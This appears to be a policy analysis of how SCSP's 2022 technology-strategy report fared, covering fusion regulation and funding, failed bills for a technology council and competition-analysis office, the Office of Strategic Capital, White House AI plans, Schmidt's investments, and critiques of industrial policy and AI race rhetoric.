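SCSP thought fusion was about to leave the laboratory. Private investors had put more than $5 billion into it, and more than half of the world's 35 known fusion companies were American. SCSP feared that China would copy their designs and out-produce them, as it had with solar panels. It also thought the companies had enough funding to reach some of their technical milestones. Because it already had investors, fusion is an easier case than most deep tech. SCSP mainly asked for public money, an office and a ruling, none of which depends much on the network of volunteers.

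The plan also falls short of SCSP's own template. It gives no total cost and picks no team. SCSP left the technical route open so that several designs could compete, but as a result the plan lacks the detail an investor would need. SCSP also cites an estimate that fusion would be a $40 trillion market if it replaced just 1% of the world's energy. That is hard to take seriously, because the world spends roughly $10 trillion a year on all its energy, and 1% of that is about $100 billion a year.

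### Regulation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) met the demand on regulation in five months. On 13 April 2023 its commissioners chose the by-product approach, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). They rejected a hybrid approach that their staff had recommended and SCSP had opposed, and which could later have moved some designs to the rules for fission. Under Part 30, the NRC licenses the radioactive material that a fusion machine uses and produces. The argument for lighter rules is that fusion needs a continuous supply of fuel and has no chain reaction that could run out of control.

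The detailed rules have taken much longer. Congress wrote the by-product approach into law in July 2024, and the NRC published its proposed rule in February 2026. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, does not expect the final version until 2027. SCSP had said that the details could wait as long as the basic choice came quickly, and that has proved right. The 2023 decision let states that license radioactive materials on the NRC's behalf write their own fusion rules. Tennessee became the first to do so in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026).

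SCSP probably deserves little credit for the NRC's decision. The NRC traces it to a 2019 law that required it to prepare for advanced reactors, including fusion, and to a 2020 instruction to its staff to develop options. The law firm Hogan Lovells also argued for a lighter approach in a 2020 paper that SCSP cites. According to the NRC's *Fusion Machine Rulemaking Status*, the outside letters it received while drafting the rule came from the Fusion Industry Association, the fusion company Helion and the organisation of state regulators. The letters date from 2024 and 2025, when the industry was clearly making its own case to the NRC, so they can't show who influenced the 2023 vote.

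### Money

The milestone programme pays companies when they reach agreed technical targets, so they carry much of the risk of failure. The Energy Department modelled it on a NASA programme for commercial spacecraft. SCSP thought the NASA programme had worked because the agency committed $500 million over five years at the outset, which let companies plan ahead.

In May 2023 the department chose eight fusion companies to share $46 million. Later awards have been larger. In October 2026 the laser fusion company Xcimer completed an agreement for up to $30.5 million, about two-thirds of what all eight companies shared in the first round, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026). Xcimer must meet milestones to receive the money. The department also still funds the partnerships between companies and national laboratories that SCSP wanted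 to keep. It made $8.5 million in new awards for them in November 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *DOE's Office of Science Announces $8.5 Million for Innovative Fusion Energy* (2026).

The programme has survived a change of president, but companies still lack the long-term commitment that SCSP wanted. When the department published a fusion roadmap in October 2025, it said the document did not commit it to any level of funding, according to the trade publication Power Technology. It released the final version in June 2026, while the administration was proposing to cut fusion spending by about $40 million in the next budget (Marshall, 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*).

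Others had asked for this money before SCSP. Congress created the milestone programme in the Energy Act of 2020. That year *Powering the Future*, a long-range plan for American fusion research, warned that without strong support the country would lose its chance to lead a private fusion industry. SCSP took part of its case for long-term funding from Senate testimony by Bob Mumgaard, the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which later became one of the programme's eight winners. Mumgaard knew the subject well, but his company stood to gain from the advice, and the Council would face the same conflict of interest with almost every expert it consulted.

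### The office and the mission manager

The Energy Department created an Office of Fusion when it reorganised in November 2025, three years after SCSP proposed one. This formally meets the demand, but it is less clear that it has changed how the department works, since the Office of Science, which SCSP considered the wrong place for a commercial mission, announced the company partnerships a year later.

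SCSP suggested that the department's existing fusion coordinator could become the national mission manager. In 2025 SCSP was still asking for a "Fusion Lead" with the authority and budget to do the job, which suggests that nobody had yet received them.

That later request came from a commission on scaling up fusion that SCSP had set up. SCSP's *Bipartisan Commission Releases Final Report, Urges Bold National Strategy* lists Senator James Risch and SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari, among the co-chairs. The commission wanted the government to declare fusion a national security priority and make a one-time investment of $10 billion. Its final report, SCSP (2025), came out in October, a month before the reorganisation. The timing makes it plausible that the commission had some influence on the new office, but companies wanted an office too, and one had suggested to SCSP in 2022 that the department's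 nuclear energy office serve as a model. The commission is the best-documented sign of SCSP's influence on fusion policy, but it shows only that a private group could get a senator to back its proposals, not that the group changed what the government did.

### How near any plant is to the grid

No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. SCSP expected that by 2024 or 2025 companies would produce more energy from a fusion reaction than they put in. A government laboratory did this first, in December 2022, though its lasers drew far more electrical energy than the reaction released. In February 2026 the NRC still described companies as aiming for this "break-even" in the middle to late 2020s.

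Helion's plant has the earliest start date. The company agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with power from 2028 and began building in Washington state in 2025. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. In August 2026, Tennessee licensed Type One Energy to begin work at the site of a former coal plant. The company will build a prototype first and expects its 400-megawatt power plant to be fully running by 2034, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026).

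Three plants by 2030 would therefore require Helion to keep to its schedule and at least two other companies to beat theirs by years. The goal was already too ambitious in 2022, when the companies themselves spoke of pilot plants in 2030 at the earliest and power on the grid in the early 2030s. SCSP hoped competition for public money would shorten those timetables, but $50 million was unlikely to do that. The department's roadmap aims for pilot plants in the mid-2030s, according to Jamison's *DOE Unveils Finalized National Fusion Energy Roadmap to Advance Commercial Deployment* (2026). That is much closer to the target of 2035 to 2040 in the National Academies' 2021 study, *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid*. In *U.S. DOE Finalizes Roadmap to Accelerate Commercial Fusion* (2026), the law firm Orrick counts that study among the roadmap's foundations.

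## How was the report received, and what became of its proposed institutions?

There is little public evidence of how outside readers received the November report. Rice and Hoffman praised it, but both were SCSP advisers. The institutions it recommended had been publicly proposed before it appeared. NSCAI, under Schmidt, proposed the Technology Competitiveness Council in its final report of March 2021. Members of Congress introduced bills for the Council and for the Office of Global Competition Analysis in June 2022, five months before SCSP published its report. Support for those bills is therefore poor evidence of SCSP's influence.

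### The Council in Congress

Don Bacon, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced the Council bill in the House with one other Republican and two Democrats. Albon (2022), in *Lawmakers propose technology competitiveness council to champion US innovation*, described it as a response to NSCAI's warning that the country could fall behind in AI. Under *H. R. 8027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022), the vice president would chair the Council. The other members would be the heads of seven departments, the budget director, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the trade representative and the president's main policy advisers. A new assistant to the president would run the staff. Each year the Council would send the president a National Technology Strategy comparing American industries with those of rivals and identifying important research that companies were neglecting.

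The bill's Council was a weaker body than the one SCSP described. The bill required the Council to "synchronize" budgets with the strategy, in consultation with the budget office, but gave it no power to make a department spend differently. It didn't mention mission managers, private investors or plans for single technologies, and every member it named was a federal official. If the bill had passed, SCSP would still have had to persuade the Council to adopt its process.

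Bacon also drafted an amendment, listed by the House Rules Committee as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-54*, that would have added the Council to the defence authorisation bill for 2023. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach proposals that could not pass alone. Neither the amendment nor the original bill established the Council. LegiScan's *US HB8027* (2022) lists the original bill as dead, with no action after its referral to the House science committee. Another House bill, introduced in August 2024, called for a presidential strategy on national competitiveness and technology. According to Congress Docket's *Ensuring America's Competitiveness and Technological Leadership Act* (2024), it went to committee the day it was introduced and got no further.

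No president created the Council, which is more telling than the failure of these bills, since most bills die in committee. Bill Clinton set up the National Economic Council by executive order in 1993, and Biden or Trump could have set up a technology council the same way, without Congress.

The idea survived in a narrower form. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, recommended a coordination office for biotechnology inside the Executive Office of the President. Schmidt was a member of that commission too.

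### The Office in Congress

The Office came closer to becoming law. Its first sponsors were the Democratic senators Michael Bennet and Mark Warner and the Republican Ben Sasse. In *The American Technology Leadership Act*, they pointed out that the Pentagon compares American ships, tanks and aircraft with those of other countries, while no federal body did the same for AI or quantum computing. Bennet planned to put the Office into the intelligence authorisation act for 2023, according to *Warner, Bennet, Sasse Unveil Legislation to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2022) from Warner's office, but that attempt failed.

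Sasse left the Senate in January 2023, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, took his place as a sponsor. The three senators reintroduced the bill under a new name that June (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness*, 2023). The Washington Times (2023) linked the bill to a call by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, for a second large package of China legislation.

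A week later the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimously approved an intelligence bill for 2024 that included the Office, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet Secures Key Provisions in Intelligence Authorization Act* (2023). The vote is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the Office, because the bill was long and also covered the intelligence agencies' funding, and Warner chaired the committee. But the provision was strongly worded. Section 501 would have required the president to establish the Office, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4443, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023).

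The committee issued that report on 13 July. Two weeks later the Senate passed the intelligence bill as part of its defence bill, without section 501. The contents list in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) shows that most of the neighbouring sections were missing too, including ones on export controls, foreign purchases of property near sensitive sites and threats from foreign communications technology. The surviving section let intelligence agencies lend staff to the Commerce Department.

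That pattern suggests a dispute over committee jurisdiction more than a judgement on the Office. Several of the lost sections covered matters that belong to other Senate committees, and the Senate had referred the separate bill for the Office, the *Global Technology Leadership Act*, to its Commerce Committee. If so, the Office ran into the same divided responsibility that SCSP wanted it to help overcome.

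Congress has apparently not taken up the Office again, but some members still want part of its work done. In 2026 House members drafted a bill that would give the State Department 180 days to compare Chinese AI systems with American ones. Dang's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* reports that the department has never before been required to deliver such an assessment. A Senate bill introduced in August also calls for a report on Chinese AI (AIP, *China AI Power Report Act of 2026*, 2026). Such reports cover one technology at one moment, whereas the Office would have compared many technologies continuously.

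Congress may also have become less inclined to create such institutions. The *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* from ICAS, a Washington think tank, argues that Congress set the direction of policy on China for much of the past decade but mostly reacted to the president in the first half of 2026.

### What the government built instead

The government did create bodies that do parts of the work SCSP proposed. For analysis, the National Science Foundation funded a one-year pilot, the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, led by Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University with researchers from universities around the country. Its September 2023 report used cases such as semiconductors and medicines to show how data could guide public investment. The network studied this question more carefully than SCSP had, but it had no formal role in federal decisions.

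The strongest of the new bodies is the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which deals with money. The Pentagon set it up in December 2022, weeks after SCSP's report, so the planning must have begun before the report came out. The *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the Senate's defence bill for 2024 proposed making the office permanent and letting it try out loan guarantees. The final law made the office permanent and let it lend. The tracker lists neither the Council nor the Office of Global Competition Analysis in either chamber's bill.

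The office also works with the Small Business Administration to back private investment funds. The funds can borrow with a government guarantee and defer repayment for years, which lets them wait longer for returns from deep tech companies.

The office's first loan, in August 2025, was $150 million to MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. It was part of a larger deal in which the Pentagon also bought shares, guaranteed a minimum price for ten years and promised to ensure buyers for a new magnet factory's output. Few federal projects have come closer to what SCSP meant by an action plan, since the deal combined a production goal with capital and assured demand. But the Pentagon negotiated it with one company, and no public process of scanning and comparison preceded it.

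Planning has moved into the White House, mostly for AI. In October 2023, Biden created a White House AI Council that included many of the department heads listed in Bacon's bill. The council was to coordinate the agencies carrying out his executive order on AI, much of which concerned safety, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. SCSP had warned that a later president could undo a body not established by statute.

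Trump instead asked a few senior advisers for a plan. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, contains more than 90 policy actions, covering subjects from data centres to exports. It resembles a Technology Action Plan mainly in name, since it has no single technical goal, overall cost or mission manager. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched that November to speed up scientific research with AI, fits SCSP's template better because it has a lead department (Energy), an official in charge, and a 270-day deadline for a first demonstration.

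None of these bodies has the job of enforcing technology plans from one administration to the next, as the Council would have had. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in *Pallone Remarks at Legislative Hearing on Securing U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) that China was advancing an integrated industrial strategy while "the Trump Administration is dismantling ours". That is an opponent's description, and it doesn't fit an administration that was buying shares in Intel and MP Materials. The government was intervening more boldly than SCSP had proposed, but deal by deal. In November 2025, a Council on Foreign Relations task force was still proposing new tools for economic security.

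Congress has not chartered the U.S. Advanced Technology Forum or a close equivalent. America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investor in hardware and other deep tech that Schmidt supported, does some of what SCSP wanted the Forum to do, but it was already operating in 2022. SCSP has taken on some of the convening itself through the AI+ Expo, which it has held in Washington since 2024 for companies, officials and researchers. This arrangement is close to the private nonprofit model that SCSP had rated lowest.

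### SCSP's later plans

SCSP also kept writing the plans it had wanted the Council to write. In 2023 and 2024 it published national action plans for fields including biotechnology, advanced networks and microelectronics. Its 2024 energy plan kept fusion but added more speculative technologies. According to New Space Economy's *Next Generation Energy Action Plan*, one was space-based solar power, which would collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy to Earth. Around the change of administration in January 2025, SCSP published a series of memos addressed to the president. SCSP can keep producing such documents while its donors fund it, but as a think tank it can't appoint a mission manager or make a department follow its plans.

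### Schmidt's investments

Critics have written far more about Schmidt than about the report. In October 2022, a few weeks before the report appeared, CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired NSCAI, which was then recommending large increases in federal spending on AI. CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule. In December Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, how the Pentagon had handled conflicts of interest when Schmidt served on its advisory bodies.

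The usual reply is that people who know a technology well tend to have money in it, and that a panel without them would give worse advice. This is partly right. *Competing with China for the Century* (Brown, 2023) is a good example. Michael Brown had run the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and was a partner at the venture firm Shield Capital by the time he testified to a House committee in July 2023. He cited an essay by Schmidt several times and, much like SCSP, asked for ambitious technical goals and a presidential assistant to coordinate strategy. He also wanted lower capital gains taxes for investors who hold stakes in critical technologies for longer, which would address a weakness in the venture system and also benefit firms like his.

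Such advice can be right even when it is self-interested, but somebody without a stake has to check it. The objection is therefore stronger against SCSP's process, which used investor volunteers and anonymous reports, than against its diagnosis. Publishing lists of each contributor's holdings would have answered much of the criticism with little effort.

### Picking winners

Economists objected to this kind of policy long before SCSP existed. They argue that officials know less about a market than the companies in it, and that politics makes it hard to stop funding failures. The standard example is Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee of $535 million. Supporters reply that the Energy Department also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it early, and that the department, like any investor, should be judged on its whole portfolio.

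Brown answers the objection by separating the choice of technologies from the choice of companies. The government would decide that the country must lead in quantum computing, for example, and competition would decide which American or allied firm did so. Most of the money he proposes is for federal R&D, where this separation is easiest. He wants federal R&D to rise to 2% of GDP, or about $400 billion a year. He also proposes a fund of at least $25 billion a year, matched by states and cities, for laboratories and factories.

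The distinction works well for research grants and prizes, but less well for factories, since somebody has to choose who builds them. Under SCSP's template, planners also name the best team or teams for each goal, so SCSP can't rely on Brown's answer. It has a better defence in the milestone payments it recommended for fusion, which limit how much the public loses if planners choose badly.

### The race with China

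The last criticism is that talk of a race is itself dangerous. In a 2018 paper on AI, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued generally that such talk can make each side feel less secure and discourage cooperation, and that it tempts developers to cut corners on safety even if no real race has begun. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who later became president of the messaging service Signal, made a related argument against NSCAI and its chairman in 2021. She argued that big technology companies used the rivalry with China to win public money and resist regulation, and that a national research cloud would probably run on their infrastructure. SCSP repeated the call for such a cloud a year later.

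SCSP argues that the rivalry is real whatever Americans call it, and that China's own plans and spending prove this. That is a fair answer to the claim that the race is only rhetoric, but it doesn't address the worry about safety, because two countries in a real race have even more reason to cut corners. Brown, who referred repeatedly to "Sputnik moments" in his testimony, saw a different risk. He thought the worst outcome would be to stir up hostility towards China without making the investments that competition required.

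Schmidt has since moved some way towards the critics. In 2022 SCSP welcomed the policy of keeping as large a lead as possible and did not consider what a rival might do to stop it. In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They opposed a crash programme to build AI far beyond human ability, because China would see it as a bid for permanent dominance and might sabotage it. They expected the threat of sabotage to restrain both countries, much as nuclear weapons do. They still wanted the United States to make more of its own chips and drones.

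That August, Schmidt and the researcher Selina Xu argued in a *New York Times* article that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with superhuman AI, while China was putting existing AI to use across its economy. The 2022 Economy report had made a similar point about adoption.
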